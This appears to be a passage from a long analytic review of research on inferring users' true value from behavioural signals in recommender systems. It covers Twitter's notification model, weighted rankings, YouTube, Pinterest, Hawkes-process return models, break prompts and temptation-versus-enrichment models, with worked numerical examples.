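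3. Once someone has pressed the button, knowing what led up to the press adds nothing about value. The paper calls this one-sided conditional independence, and the reasoning is that people only press when they are sure.

Under the second assumption, the press rate depends only on the variables that have arrows into the button. In the final network these are value, viewing the tab, clicking and opening. The 14 behaviours other than the button could form 16,384 patterns, but viewing, clicking and opening form at most eight, so the modeller needs far fewer press rates.

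The third assumption makes it possible to calculate those rates from four inputs. They are the observed behaviours, the overall share of valued notifications, the probability of value after a press, and how often people view, click and open notifications that they do or don't value. Milli and colleagues set the overall share to 0.5 and the probability after a press to 0. (With exactly 0, the third assumption holds automatically. If no pressed notification is valued, then no pressed notification that someone clicked first is valued either.)

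They estimated the last input by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with notifications that its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, and that value affects behaviour the same way in both groups. Suppose users click on 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones. Then the click rate is 7% for unvalued notifications and must be 13% for valued ones, since the average of 7 and 13 is 10.

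All presses on clicked notifications fall on unvalued ones, so the modeller calculates the press rate by dividing the number of those presses by the number of unvalued clicked notifications.

### Why clicks first counted against value

These calculations go wrong if the network omits something that affects the press rate. Suppose the model assumes a press rate of 2% on all unvalued notifications, as before, but the rate is really 4% on those that users click, because reading the tweet is how they find out that they don't want it. If 25% of clicked notifications are unvalued, 1% of clicked notifications get a press. The model divides 1% by 2% and infers that 50% are unvalued. If 60% were really unvalued, 2.4% would get a press, and the model would infer that 120% are unvalued, which is a probability of value of −20%.

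Both kinds of error appeared when Milli and colleagues fitted three networks to three days of data on all interactions with these notifications, from millions of users. The naive network has arrows only from value to each behaviour. The intermediate one adds the steps the app requires, such as clicking or opening before replying. The full one also has arrows from clicking and opening to the button. The table shows the estimated probability of value after each behaviour, averaged over whatever else the user did. The paper's main results replace negative estimates with 0, so the table uses the original figures from its appendix.

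| Behaviour | Naive network | Without arrows from click and open to the button | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off phone notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicking in the tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Many active minutes afterwards | −1.092 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watching the video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | −0.525 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
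| Clicking a link | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | −0.254 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Favouriting | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The naive network assumes that all unvalued notifications have the same press rate. Since half of all notifications are unvalued by assumption, that rate is twice the overall average, and no group should exceed it. But the −1.194 for clicks implies that people who clicked pressed about 4.4 times as often as the average recipient. People who turned off their notifications pressed about 200 times as often as average.

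The intermediate network gives fewer impossible answers but still puts most behaviours below the starting value of 0.5, which would make clicking on a notification a sign of not wanting it. Milli and colleagues found that people tended to click or open a notification before pressing the button, although the app didn't require it. Once they added the two arrows, the values for every behaviour except turning off notifications rose above 0.5. They expect the same problem on other platforms, since people often have to look at something before they can reject it.

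In the full network, the probability of value is 0.906 if someone opens a notification from the home screen and then stays active in the app for a long time. If they click in the tab and stay just as long, it is 0.641, about the same as for a click alone. This makes sense because a person who clicks in the tab was already using the app, so the notification probably isn't why they stayed. The network learned this difference without anyone building it in, and a plain weighted sum of behaviours could not express it.

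### What the model took on trust

The figures for clicks and opens owe less to the button than they seem to. To get the unvalued share of clicked notifications, the full network divides the press rate for all of them by the press rate for the unvalued ones. But Milli and colleagues had calculated the second rate from an assumed number of unvalued clicks, so the presses cancel out. If the three days of data consisted mostly of chosen notifications, the result is simply

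$$P(V=0 \mid \text{click}) = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{click rate on random notifications}}{\text{click rate on chosen notifications}}.$$

With the invented rates of 7% and 10%, this is 0.35, so the probability of value is 0.65. The model's actual figure of 0.652 implies almost the same ratio of click rates. The full network will therefore assign clicks a probability of value above 0.5 whenever chosen notifications get more clicks than random ones. An algorithm trained to get clicks can meet that condition whether or not anyone values the notifications. Milli and colleagues give the same warning about historical data and call their estimate heuristic, suitable for a rough answer.

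The button presses do matter for behaviours that follow a click. If people who click and then reply press the button a fifth as often as everyone who clicks, the unvalued share falls from 0.35 to 0.07, close to the model's estimate for replies. So the anchor mainly determines how much more value the model assigns to a reply or a retweet than to a click, and the comparison with random notifications determines the value it assigns to a click.

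That comparison depends heavily on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that random notifications have no value. If users valued 20% of them and the click rates were still 7% and 10%, the probability of value after a click would be 0.75 instead of 0.65.

The paper argues that the other assumed figure, the 0.5 for chosen notifications, matters little because it only rescales the results. Changing it does preserve their order, but their level matters when Twitter decides whether to send a notification at all. If users value only a quarter of the chosen notifications, every probability of being unvalued grows by half. The probability that a notification is valued then falls from 0.652 to 0.478 for a click and from 0.932 to 0.898 for a reply, so replies still rank above clicks.

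The rarity of presses causes two more problems, the first of which is noise. At the press rates in the first example, a pattern that occurs 400 times should produce two presses. By chance it might produce none or five, which would put the estimated unvalued share at 0% or 62.5%. With millions of users, common patterns occur often enough for this noise to average out.

But more data won't help if the people who press the button are unusual. Suppose one user in ten presses it on 20% of the notifications they don't value and the rest never press it, which again averages 2%. Any behaviour found only among the people who never press it would get a probability of value of 1, however much they disliked what they saw. The perfect score for quoting may therefore mean that people who quote tweets love them. But people also quote tweets to mock them, and the score may instead mean that people who quote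 ignore the button or don't go back to the tab to press it.

The assumption that nobody presses the button on something they value seems less worrying. Someone might press it because a friend they like tweets too often, but the estimates would hardly change if this explained one press in twenty.

### Five kinds of validity evidence

Milli and colleagues report no engagement figures, because they expect their measure to differ from engagement and so don't want to judge it that way. They turn instead to AERA's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the leading handbook for people who design tests. It distinguishes five kinds of evidence for validity. (The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA and NCME, two of the three associations behind it, are consulting their members on a revision.)

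Evidence based on content concerns whether the measurement covers the whole construct. If a platform recorded only clicks, no model could derive a worthwhile measure of value from them, so Milli and colleagues urge platforms to give users richer ways to respond. Twitter recorded 15 behaviours, but none would show that a user later regretted an hour of scrolling.

Evidence based on cognitive processes concerns whether people act for the reasons the model assumes. Researchers can check a reading test by asking pupils to think aloud as they answer, and on Twitter they could ask people why they pressed the button. Milli and colleagues note that favouriting would make a poor anchor because people also do it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, but their model still gives a favourite 0.949.

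Evidence based on internal structure concerns whether the parts of the measurement relate to each other as theory predicts. Milli and colleagues tested only this, and the results are mixed. They expected most behaviours to raise the probability of value, and they revised the network after it failed to show this. Such revision is normal, but the final agreement is partly a result of it and so can't serve as an independent test. The result about active minutes is better evidence because they hadn't adjusted the network to produce it.

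Evidence based on relations with other variables would come from outside the model. For example, estimated value should predict which content users say in surveys that they value, and it shouldn't vary with the race or sex of a tweet's author. Milli and other colleagues later surveyed people about Twitter's timeline but didn't test this model.

Evidence based on consequences would come from using the measure. If Twitter ranked notifications by estimated value and more people complained or quit, that would be a reason to revise the measure. The paper reports no such trial.

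The lack of a user survey is probably the most serious gap. In their introduction, Milli and colleagues give angry replies as an example of engagement without value, yet the model assigns a reply 0.932. Perhaps few replies to notifications were angry, or perhaps people who reply angrily rarely press the button afterwards, in which case the model counts their angry replies as valuable. We can't tell from the button presses which explanation is right, but we probably could by asking users about a few thousand notifications.

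### Back to weights

Two years later, Milli, Pierson and Garg returned to the ordinary weighted sum in *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023). They call automated approaches like the Twitter model intriguing, but observe that companies keep using simple weights because employees can understand and adjust them. Most automated models also ignore how publishers respond to a ranking, which people may be better at anticipating. So they ask how a company should choose its weights.

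Their answer depends on three properties of a behaviour. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to show the behaviour towards the better of two items. Variance is how much random error the system makes in predicting it. Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for producers to provoke it artificially, for instance with a clickbait title. In the model, two producers compete for one user, and the user benefits when the better item ranks first. The weights that make this most likely are

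$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{value-faithfulness of } j}{\text{variance of } j}.$$

Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6, while clicks have 1 for both. The best weights are then 0.5 for likes and 1 for clicks, so clicks get twice the weight even though they are less faithful. With these weights, the better item ranks first 87% of the time. Weighting by faithfulness alone, at 3 to 1, lowers this to 83%, because the system relies too much on its noisy predictions of likes.

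Surprisingly, strategy-robustness has no effect on the best weights for the user. Both producers face the same costs, so they put in the same effort and neither gains an advantage. Both would waste less effort, and so be better off, if the behaviours were hard to manipulate. But the result for users assumes that manipulation leaves the items unchanged. If publishers respond to the weights by writing angrier posts, as some told Facebook they had, the user has two worse items to choose from.

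Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The data contain no measure of value, so they gave a "love" reaction a value of one and every other reaction a value equal to its correlation with "love". They describe this as a simplified version of the anchor method. For each month of 2017, they estimated weights and used them to rank the next month's links, including only links with at least 100,000 views. For comparison, they ranked the links by faithfulness alone and by Facebook's own weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes.

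Their weights favoured "love" and "wow", while weights based on faithfulness alone favoured "love" and "like". The top links under their weights had more value than those under the faithfulness-only weights or Facebook's weights, contained less misinformation according to Facebook's fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality sites. The advantage in value over Facebook's weights is weak evidence, because Facebook's formula counts "angry" the same as "love" and was unlikely to do well on a measure based on "love". The results on misinformation and site quality are stronger evidence, since neither was used to set the weights. But they support "love" as a sign of quality, which may differ from what users want.

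### A related model at YouTube

No platform seems to have adopted the Twitter network in its original form, and X's feed still uses hand-set weights. The closest recent system is one that Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) developed at Google, which ranks YouTube Shorts. Their paper, *Mend the Measurement Gap*, does not cite the Twitter paper. Their system also treats behaviours as noisy measurements of a hidden value, but it replaces the single yes or no with three numbers for each viewer and video. These represent consumption, how actively the viewer responds, and valence, which is whether the response is positive or negative.

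A neural network estimates these hidden numbers, then uses them to predict watch time, completion, likes, dislikes and survey answers. The consumption number can affect only the predictions of watch time and completion, while the predictions of explicit feedback depend on the other two numbers together. A separate part of the model predicts the same signals using only the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session so far, and the hidden numbers account for whatever this part fails to predict. A like from someone who likes everything therefore counts for less, which partly answers the objection that people who press like or dislike are unusual.

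This correction has a large effect on predictions of likes. Chang and colleagues measure accuracy with a score for predicting rare events, on which 1 is perfect. Predictions from video length, habits and session alone score 0.186, and those from the hidden numbers alone score 0.072. Combining the two raises the score to 0.319, compared with 0.252 for YouTube's previous model. The new model also predicts dislikes and watch time better than the previous one, but completion slightly worse.

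Chang and colleagues rely less on trusted signals than Twitter does. They use surveys and negative feedback only to determine which end of the valence scale is good, and they don't specify how likely value is after a dislike. They offer no identification proof, relying instead on the model's structure and a check that its results are consistent. In each of three separately trained versions, videos that viewers liked and videos that drew explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart in valence. This makes it unlikely that the scale is an accident of training, but it could still be consistently measuring something other than value.

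The final score combines valence with consumption and omits active response, because a strong response may be hostile. Consumption raises a video's score when people watch it more than its length, their habits and the session would predict. People also watch a video more than predicted when it is hard to stop watching, so the score probably still counts some impulse viewing as value.

In a 14-day experiment on real users, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67% without harming the other measures the team monitored. The Twitter paper lacks such a trial. However, Chang and colleagues do not define the metric, and if it draws on the same likes and surveys that trained the model, it is not an independent check.

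*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses questionnaire answers as its trusted signal, on the assumption that they directly reflect users' true satisfaction. An answer to a direct question is easier to interpret than a press on "See less often". But answers are scarce and, as with button presses, the people who give them may differ from those who don't.

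## Inferring benefit from whether people come back

Questionnaire answers and presses on "See less often" are scarce, but every app has a record of when each user opened it. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to infer utility from that record. In the session model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, the deliberate System 2 alone decides whether to open the app. Agarwal and colleagues drop this assumption because people also reach for their phones on impulse. They let both System 2 and the impulsive System 1 bring the user back, and try to separate the two by timing. They assume that a visit that appealed only to impulse makes the user more likely to return for a short time, while a worthwhile visit does so for much longer.

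### How one visit leads to another

Their model is a Hawkes process, which describes events that make further events more likely. Earthquakes are a standard example, since each one can set off aftershocks. The central quantity is the intensity $\lambda(t)$, the rate at which a person is visiting at time $t$, for instance in visits per day:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \alpha\,\beta\, e^{-\beta (t-t')}$$

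The base rate $\mu$ is how often the person would visit regardless of what happened before. Each earlier visit, at time $t'$, initially raises the rate by $\alpha\beta$, and this increase decays at rate $\beta$. The increase integrates to $\alpha$ over time, so $\alpha$ is the expected number of further visits that one visit directly triggers, and $\beta$ determines how soon they come.

Triggered visits can trigger more visits. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the long-run average rate $R$ satisfies $R = \mu + 0.6R$, which gives $R = 2.5\mu$. The strength $\alpha$ has to stay below 1, or visits would multiply without limit.

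### A fast effect and a slow one

Agarwal and colleagues give every visit two bumps, an impulsive one (1) and one that comes from utility (2). A visit $t-t'$ days ago now adds

$$\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}, \qquad \beta_1 > \beta_2.$$

Suppose both strengths are 0.3, and the decay rates are 2 per day for impulse and 0.1 per day for utility. The visit then adds the following to the daily rate:

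| Time since the visit | Impulsive part | Utility part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.600 | 0.030 |
| 1 day | 0.081 | 0.027 |
| 3 days | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 7 days | 0.0000005 | 0.015 |

The two parts are equal after about 1.6 days. Each part eventually produces 0.3 visits, but 86% of the impulsive visits come within a day, while half of the others take more than a week. Late returns therefore provide most of the information about utility.

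Counting visits would not be enough to infer benefit. Suppose one feed has strengths of 0.6 for impulse and 0 for utility, and another has the reverse. Both lead to $2.5\mu$ visits a day in the long run, so a platform that only counts visits can't tell them apart, just as session lengths can be equal for a feed that is hard to stop scrolling and a good one. But visits come in bursts for the first feed and are more evenly spread for the second.

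### Two hidden vectors for each user

The strengths depend on what the user saw. The model represents each item by a known vector (a list of numbers) and each user by two hidden vectors of the same length, one for moreishness and one for utility. The match between an item and a hidden vector is their dot product, which ranges from −1 to 1. In the experiments, the strength is (match + 1)/4, so a match of 0.2 gives the 0.3 used above. For a whole session, the model averages the vectors of the items the user interacted with.

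For example, suppose the two numbers in each vector stand for celebrity gossip and local politics, and a user has a moreishness vector of (0.8, 0.1) and a utility vector of (0.1, 0.8). A session of pure gossip then has an impulsive strength of 0.45 and a utility strength of 0.275, and a session of pure politics has the reverse. Once the platform has estimated the utility vector, it ranks items only by how well they match it, so politics comes first. The ranking doesn't use clicks or watch time, except possibly to help describe the items.

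In this formula, even the worst session can only reduce the strength to zero, so it cannot push the rate of visits below $\mu$. A real user, however, might stay away for a month after a bad session. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) note in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* that Hawkes processes in general can express excitement but not fatigue.

### What the identification proof requires

Agarwal and colleagues' identification proof has two steps. While the content stays the same, the effect of a visit is a sum of two exponential curves, and a classic result from 1961 implies that only one pair of decay rates and strengths can produce a given sum. Changing the content then changes the strengths, and the way they change reveals the two vectors, much as in linear regression. The proof depends on several conditions:

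- The two decay rates differ.
- The item vectors and the formula that turns a match into a strength are known.
- The sessions are varied enough to cover every dimension of the item vectors.
- During at least one stretch of time, the user would see the same items whenever they arrived.
- What the user sees may depend on the date or on chance, but not on when they visited before.

Under these conditions, maximum likelihood estimates, meaning the values that make the observed visits most probable, approach the true ones as the data grow. (The published proof uses one variable for both the date of a visit and the time since it, so strictly it covers a slightly different model. The result probably survives if one keeps the two apart.)

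The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an ordinary recommender updates a person's feed after each visit. A platform could meet it by showing some users random items, though this would make their experience somewhat worse.

The theorem also shows only that a fast effect can be separated from a slow one. The researchers assume that the slow one is utility. If something else also has a slow effect, the estimate is still unique, but it does not measure utility alone.

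### Experiments on a simulated user

All the experiments use synthetic data that the researchers generated from their own model. They simulated one user and 1,000 items with vectors of ten numbers, and set the base rate to 0.3 and the decay rates to 4 and 1. Each session had one to six random items. Estimation errors shrank as the data grew, up to 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each.

That is about a million sessions for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce them. *Time is of the Essence* (2018), an earlier paper on predicting return times, included a baseline that fitted a Hawkes process to each user's last 15 sessions. Fifteen sessions would be too few to estimate the 23 unknowns here (two vectors of ten numbers, two decay rates and the base rate). Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling similar people into one "super user". A thousand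 people could supply the data in a little over three months, but the result would describe the group's utility, and the platform would already have to know who is similar.

In a second experiment, the team kept the slow decay rate at 1 and varied the fast one from 1 to 5. When the two rates were equal, the estimates of both vectors were very poor. The errors fell sharply as the gap widened, then levelled off once the fast rate reached about 4.

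The team then compared ranking by estimated utility with ranking by engagement, which they took to be the sum of the two vectors. The top ten items by estimated utility reached a utility of 0.5, the maximum on their scale. The top ten by engagement also reached it when the vectors were aligned, but fell to about half that when the vectors conflicted even slightly. In a further test, engagement ranking did worst when few of the available items were useful.

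The drop to half partly results from how the team built the items. Each item lies close to one of ten directions, so hardly any are both fairly useful and fairly moreish. At a conflict of 0.2 on the paper's scale, a typical useful item scores 0.80 on engagement and a typical moreish one 0.98, so moreish items fill most of the top ten places. On a platform with more mixed content, the loss would probably grow more gradually.

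### What else brings people back

The results show that the method works if the model is true. They can't show whether continuing to come back indicates utility, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulated user.

Some other reasons for returning do little harm to the inference. Someone who opens a news app every morning out of habit, whatever it showed them yesterday, has a higher base rate of return, and so does someone who keeps using the only app their football club posts on. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the base rate can also vary with the time of day or the season.

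The estimates go wrong when content gives people a lasting reason to return other than its benefit to them. If a week of moreish videos leaves someone with a habit that takes months to fade, visits made out of habit will raise the model's estimate of utility. So will a visit from a parent who feels obliged to return three days later to answer another parent's question in a school group. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly exclude long-term addiction, where a user's visits may no longer depend on what they experience there. They expect their estimates to point in the right direction on average, and cite earlier findings that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated. That is plausible for a typical user, but the method is meant to protect people whose use is not in their interest, and they are the most likely to return for reasons other than utility.

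Some evidence suggests that unwanted use lasts longer than a day or two. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders, reports that optional app limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks in the experiment Allcott, Gentzkow and Song published in 2022. The participants had therefore been returning for months to apps they preferred to use less. Their returns don't show how much of this use was due to particular content, but they make it risky to treat every lasting influence on whether people return as utility.

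### When success ends the need to return

The opposite error occurs when something useful, such as a job site, solves a user's problem for good and they stop coming back. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested a ranking designed to keep job seekers on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese platform where recruiters message candidates. It gave extra visibility to candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages, because they were more likely to leave. In a four-week experiment with about 20,000 users in each group, the odds of leaving were 4% lower with the new ranking, a difference that could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.13).

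Users counted as lost if they didn't log in during the four weeks, so someone who found a job in the week before the test and never came back counted as a failure. If the new ranking had been very good at finding people jobs, this measure could eventually have made it look worse.

Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins, has added a similar signal to its ranking formula. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) added the predicted probability that a user will save a Pin and then go back to it, and gave it 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%. A revisit to a particular Pin, such as a recipe, is easier to interpret than a return to the app, which could have many causes.

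Pins about crafts, parenting and health had high save rates and low revisit rates, while Pins about beauty, architecture and art showed the opposite pattern. People may go back to a picture of a beautiful house several times, but need the instructions for a shelf only once. Under the new ranking, saves of health and finance Pins fell. Some of those Pins may have been poor, but the data can't distinguish them from Pins that gave people what they needed the first time.

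Pinterest also relies mainly on the early returns that Agarwal and colleagues trust least. About 8% of saved Pins got a click from the user's own collection within the first three days, and only 1.9% in the next four. Craft and health Pins had a larger share of late clicks than Pins on most other topics, so a longer window might be fairer to them. Jiang and colleagues found that people who revisit sooner are more active over the following month, but caution that active people may come back sooner anyway.

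In both cases the company uses returns as a goal, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use them as evidence of utility. Maximizing returns can conflict with maximizing utility. Suppose one item has strengths of 0.5 for impulse and 0.1 for utility, and another has 0.1 and 0.4. The first triggers 0.6 visits and the second 0.5, so a platform that maximizes visits picks the first, although the second has four times the utility strength. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its daily user count with moreish content.

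Retention is also an insensitive measure on apps that people already use heavily. Users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou average more than two hours a day on it. In a week-long test there, a new ranking method, *SWIM* (2026), raised time in the app by 0.351% but a seven-day retention measure by only 0.048%.

### Learning when to suggest a break

Many apps let users schedule reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld propose that the platform learn when to suggest a break, with the aim of maximizing long-term interactions with the platform. Their method accounts for well-being only by assuming that exhausted users come back less.

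Their model borrows equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The user's rate of requests for content, $\lambda$, plays the predator and feeds on the user's interest, $z$, which lies between 0 and 1. If the platform answers a share $p$ of requests with a suggested break, then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \lambda\,[\,b z(1-p) - a\,], \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = z\,[\,g(1-z) - d\lambda(1-p)\,].$$

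Here $b$ is how strongly the recommendations attract the user, $a$ is the rate at which the user would otherwise drift away, $g$ is the speed at which interest recovers, and $d$ is the speed at which content uses it up. Setting both expressions to zero gives the levels of interest and requests at which the user eventually settles. If $b = 4a$ and $g/d = 10$, a user who never gets breaks settles at an interest of 0.25 and 7.5 requests a day. If the system answers half of all requests with a break, interest recovers to 0.5 and requests rise to 10 a day.

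This is the best rate for that user. In general, the best share of breaks is $1 - 2a/b$, or zero if $b$ is less than $2a$. The platform therefore suggests breaks only to users on whom its recommendations have a strong pull.

However, the 10 requests include the 5 that led to a break. The user sees 5 items a day instead of 7.5 but turns to the app more often. That may be good or bad for them, and the model has no separate measure of utility to show which.

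Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated visits based on real film ratings from the MovieLens website. It increased interactions by 5.98% compared with never suggesting a break. A much simpler rule, which suggests a break once use passes a fixed threshold, increased them by 5.74% with the best threshold, but a slightly lower threshold did harm.

In a field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform, however, such prompts increased use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random group of users, stopping for each user once they had received one. Only 18% of the group received a reminder, but late-night use across the whole group rose by 14.75% and total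 use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the reminders that some viewers liked celebrity videos more than it had estimated, and changed their feeds accordingly. The shares of games, anime and sports also rose, and stayed higher after the campaign. This explanation fits the long duration better than novelty does. The experiment is weaker evidence about plain text reminders, which give viewers nothing to enjoy and the recommender little to learn from.

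It also shows why the last condition of the Hawkes proof matters. One short video had an effect that lasted for weeks, apparently because the recommender remembered it. Someone fitting a Hawkes model to these visits could mistake the recommender's memory for the user's and conclude that the video had lasting utility. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match with users' preferences, but the platform had started the campaign because it considered so much late-night use unhealthy.

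### Models of compulsive use

Two models from 2026 are meant to represent the addiction that Agarwal and colleagues leave out. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) combines two modules with opposite objectives. The first gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user refuses it. The second gains a point when the user avoids content and loses a point for prolonged use.

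The researchers tested the system on simulated users who act partly from habit and partly by planning ahead. When both modules pursued engagement, most of the users who found nearly all content addictive became addicted. Giving one module the opposite objective reduced addiction, but many users eventually left the platform altogether. Balanced use became more stable when both modules learned from every interaction. The researchers decided in advance which simulated states were healthy and penalized long sessions, so the system can't learn whether a particular long session was worth it.

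*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies an economic theory in which a good is addictive if past consumption makes a person want more of it now. Using real viewing data, the researchers measured whether a user's "utility" from a video rises with the amount already watched in the session. In two datasets, utility rose for an average of 6.7 and 4.9 minutes before fatigue set in. They then trained a language model to imitate viewers and showed it more varied feeds, which moved the peak in utility from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3.

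But their "utility" is the predicted probability of a click plus the share of the video watched, so it measures engagement. Rising engagement early in a session might reflect compulsion, or a viewer settling into something they enjoy. Likewise, the earlier peak might mean that varied feeds free people from a compulsion, or that people like the less popular videos in them less. The simulator has no objective for the user's benefit, and a platform could use it to try to reduce or increase use. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest that companies could use the same mechanism to keep adult users for longer without burning them out.

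## Separating what enriches from what tempts: films, ratings and choices

Viewing time can't show whether a viewer is hooked or happy, but many platforms also let people rate what they have watched. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024, presented at the RecSys conference in 2025), Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck infer utility from the difference between what people choose and how they rate it. Someone may pick a clip of people falling off boats over a film about the Apollo programme, then give the clip two stars. Because they chose on impulse but rated the clip after some thought, the rating is probably closer to what it was worth to them.

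### Two scores for every item

In the model, each item has two values for a given user. Its enrichment $u$, the paper's word for utility, is the long-term benefit. Its temptation $v$ is the instant gratification. The user picks the option with the highest choice score $C$, and their rating afterwards depends on a rating score $F$:

$$C = \lambda^C u + (1-\lambda^C)\,v, \qquad F = \lambda^F u + (1-\lambda^F)\,v$$

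The weights $\lambda^C$ and $\lambda^F$ lie between 0 and 1 and show how much enrichment counts in each case. Anwar and colleagues assume that $\lambda^F$ is never smaller than $\lambda^C$. (Enrichment is roughly what System 2 cares about and temptation what System 1 cares about, but here every decision blends the two.)

Suppose a user has $\lambda^C = 0.4$ and $\lambda^F = 0.8$:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
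|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Clip | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 3.6 |

The user picks the clip and then rates it lowest. If the platform knows the weights and both of the clip's scores, it has two equations with two unknowns, $0.4u + 0.6v = 6.8$ and $0.8u + 0.2v = 3.6$. Tripling the second and subtracting the first leaves $2u = 4$, so $u = 2$ and therefore $v = 10$. In general,

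$$u = \frac{(1-\lambda^C)F - (1-\lambda^F)C}{\lambda^F - \lambda^C}.$$

If the two weights are equal, the denominator is zero and ratings add no information beyond what choices provide. If the weights are close, small errors in the scores become large errors in the estimate. An error of 1 in the rating score shifts the estimated enrichment by 1.5 with the weights above, but would shift it by 6 with $\lambda^F = 0.5$.

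### Evidence from DVD rentals

The idea that people judge films differently when they aren't about to watch them predates streaming. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail subscription service. Customers ranked the films they wanted and could keep up to three at home without late fees. They therefore chose once when they ranked films to watch later and again when they picked one at home to watch.

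Volunteers gave 500 of the films two scores from 1 to 7, a "should" score for the long-term value of watching and a "want" score for the short-term pleasure. The scores were only weakly correlated (−0.22), which suggests that they measure separate qualities rather than opposite ends of one scale. Milkman and colleagues subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score and used genre, age and other features to estimate the difference for the rest of the catalogue.

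In 101,545 rentals from March to June 2006, customers kept a film 2% longer for each standard deviation higher it scored as a "should" film. By this estimate, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers who rented two films one after the other returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the first was more serious, and 11.3% of the time if it was lighter. These effects are small, but some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived, which would hide part of the difference.

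The difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience, as it would if they were learning not to procrastinate. Milkman and colleagues therefore doubt that people were sensibly keeping a documentary at hand for the rare evening when they were in the mood for it, though customers might instead have been learning to predict their moods. Of 121 renters who explained why they had once watched the lighter film first, 64.5% said it was simply more appealing at that moment, and 31.4% said they were saving the other film for the right mood.

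The study compares choices for later with choices for now, so it supports the assumption about ratings only indirectly. It also suggests that adding a film to a watch-later list, a source of data Anwar and colleagues don't use, may be better evidence of enrichment than pressing play.

### What the user would do instead

So far the platform could rank by enrichment and put the documentary first. This stops working once the user has an outside option. Suppose that option is either idle scrolling on another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8, or studying, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3. Their choice scores are 5.2 and 5.4. The table shows the enrichment the user ends up with when the platform recommends a single item.

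| Recommendation | If the alternative is scrolling | If the alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1 (the user scrolls) | 9 (the user studies) |
| Drama | 6 | 6 |
| Clip | 2 | 2 |

When the user would otherwise be scrolling, the drama is the best recommendation, because the user would ignore the documentary. But the drama does harm if it draws the user away from studying, which is worth 9. The documentary is then the best recommendation because the user will turn it down and keep studying. Anwar and colleagues give similar examples. They would offer the science show *MythBusters* to someone who might otherwise gamble online, and an informational video to a student who should be revising.

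Their objective is therefore the enrichment of what the user actually consumes, on or off the platform, rather than of what the platform recommends. Under this objective, a platform might have to show a video in the hope that the viewer leaves, which few companies would willingly do.

Extra recommendations can also do harm. If the platform shows the clip next to the drama, the user takes the clip and gets 2 instead of 6. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, users always take what is best for them, so the platform can try out unusual items with almost no loss. Here, a wider selection is more likely to include something very tempting, so users lose more while the platform learns what they like.

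Temptation also changes what a platform needs to know about the outside option. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of demand on Netflix, defines this option as watching nothing on Netflix that day and sets its average utility to zero. Setting it to zero is harmless if people choose what is best for them, because only the differences in utility between options matter and choices reveal those. But if people give in to temptation, turning Netflix down shows only that something else appealed to them more, and the platform needs separate evidence of whether that alternative was better for them.

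### Why a greedy policy is optimal

Anwar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy over many rounds is greedy, meaning that in each round it recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment for that round alone, including what the user gets elsewhere if they decline. The platform therefore doesn't have to plan ahead, for instance by saving its best film for an evening when the user is likely to accept it.

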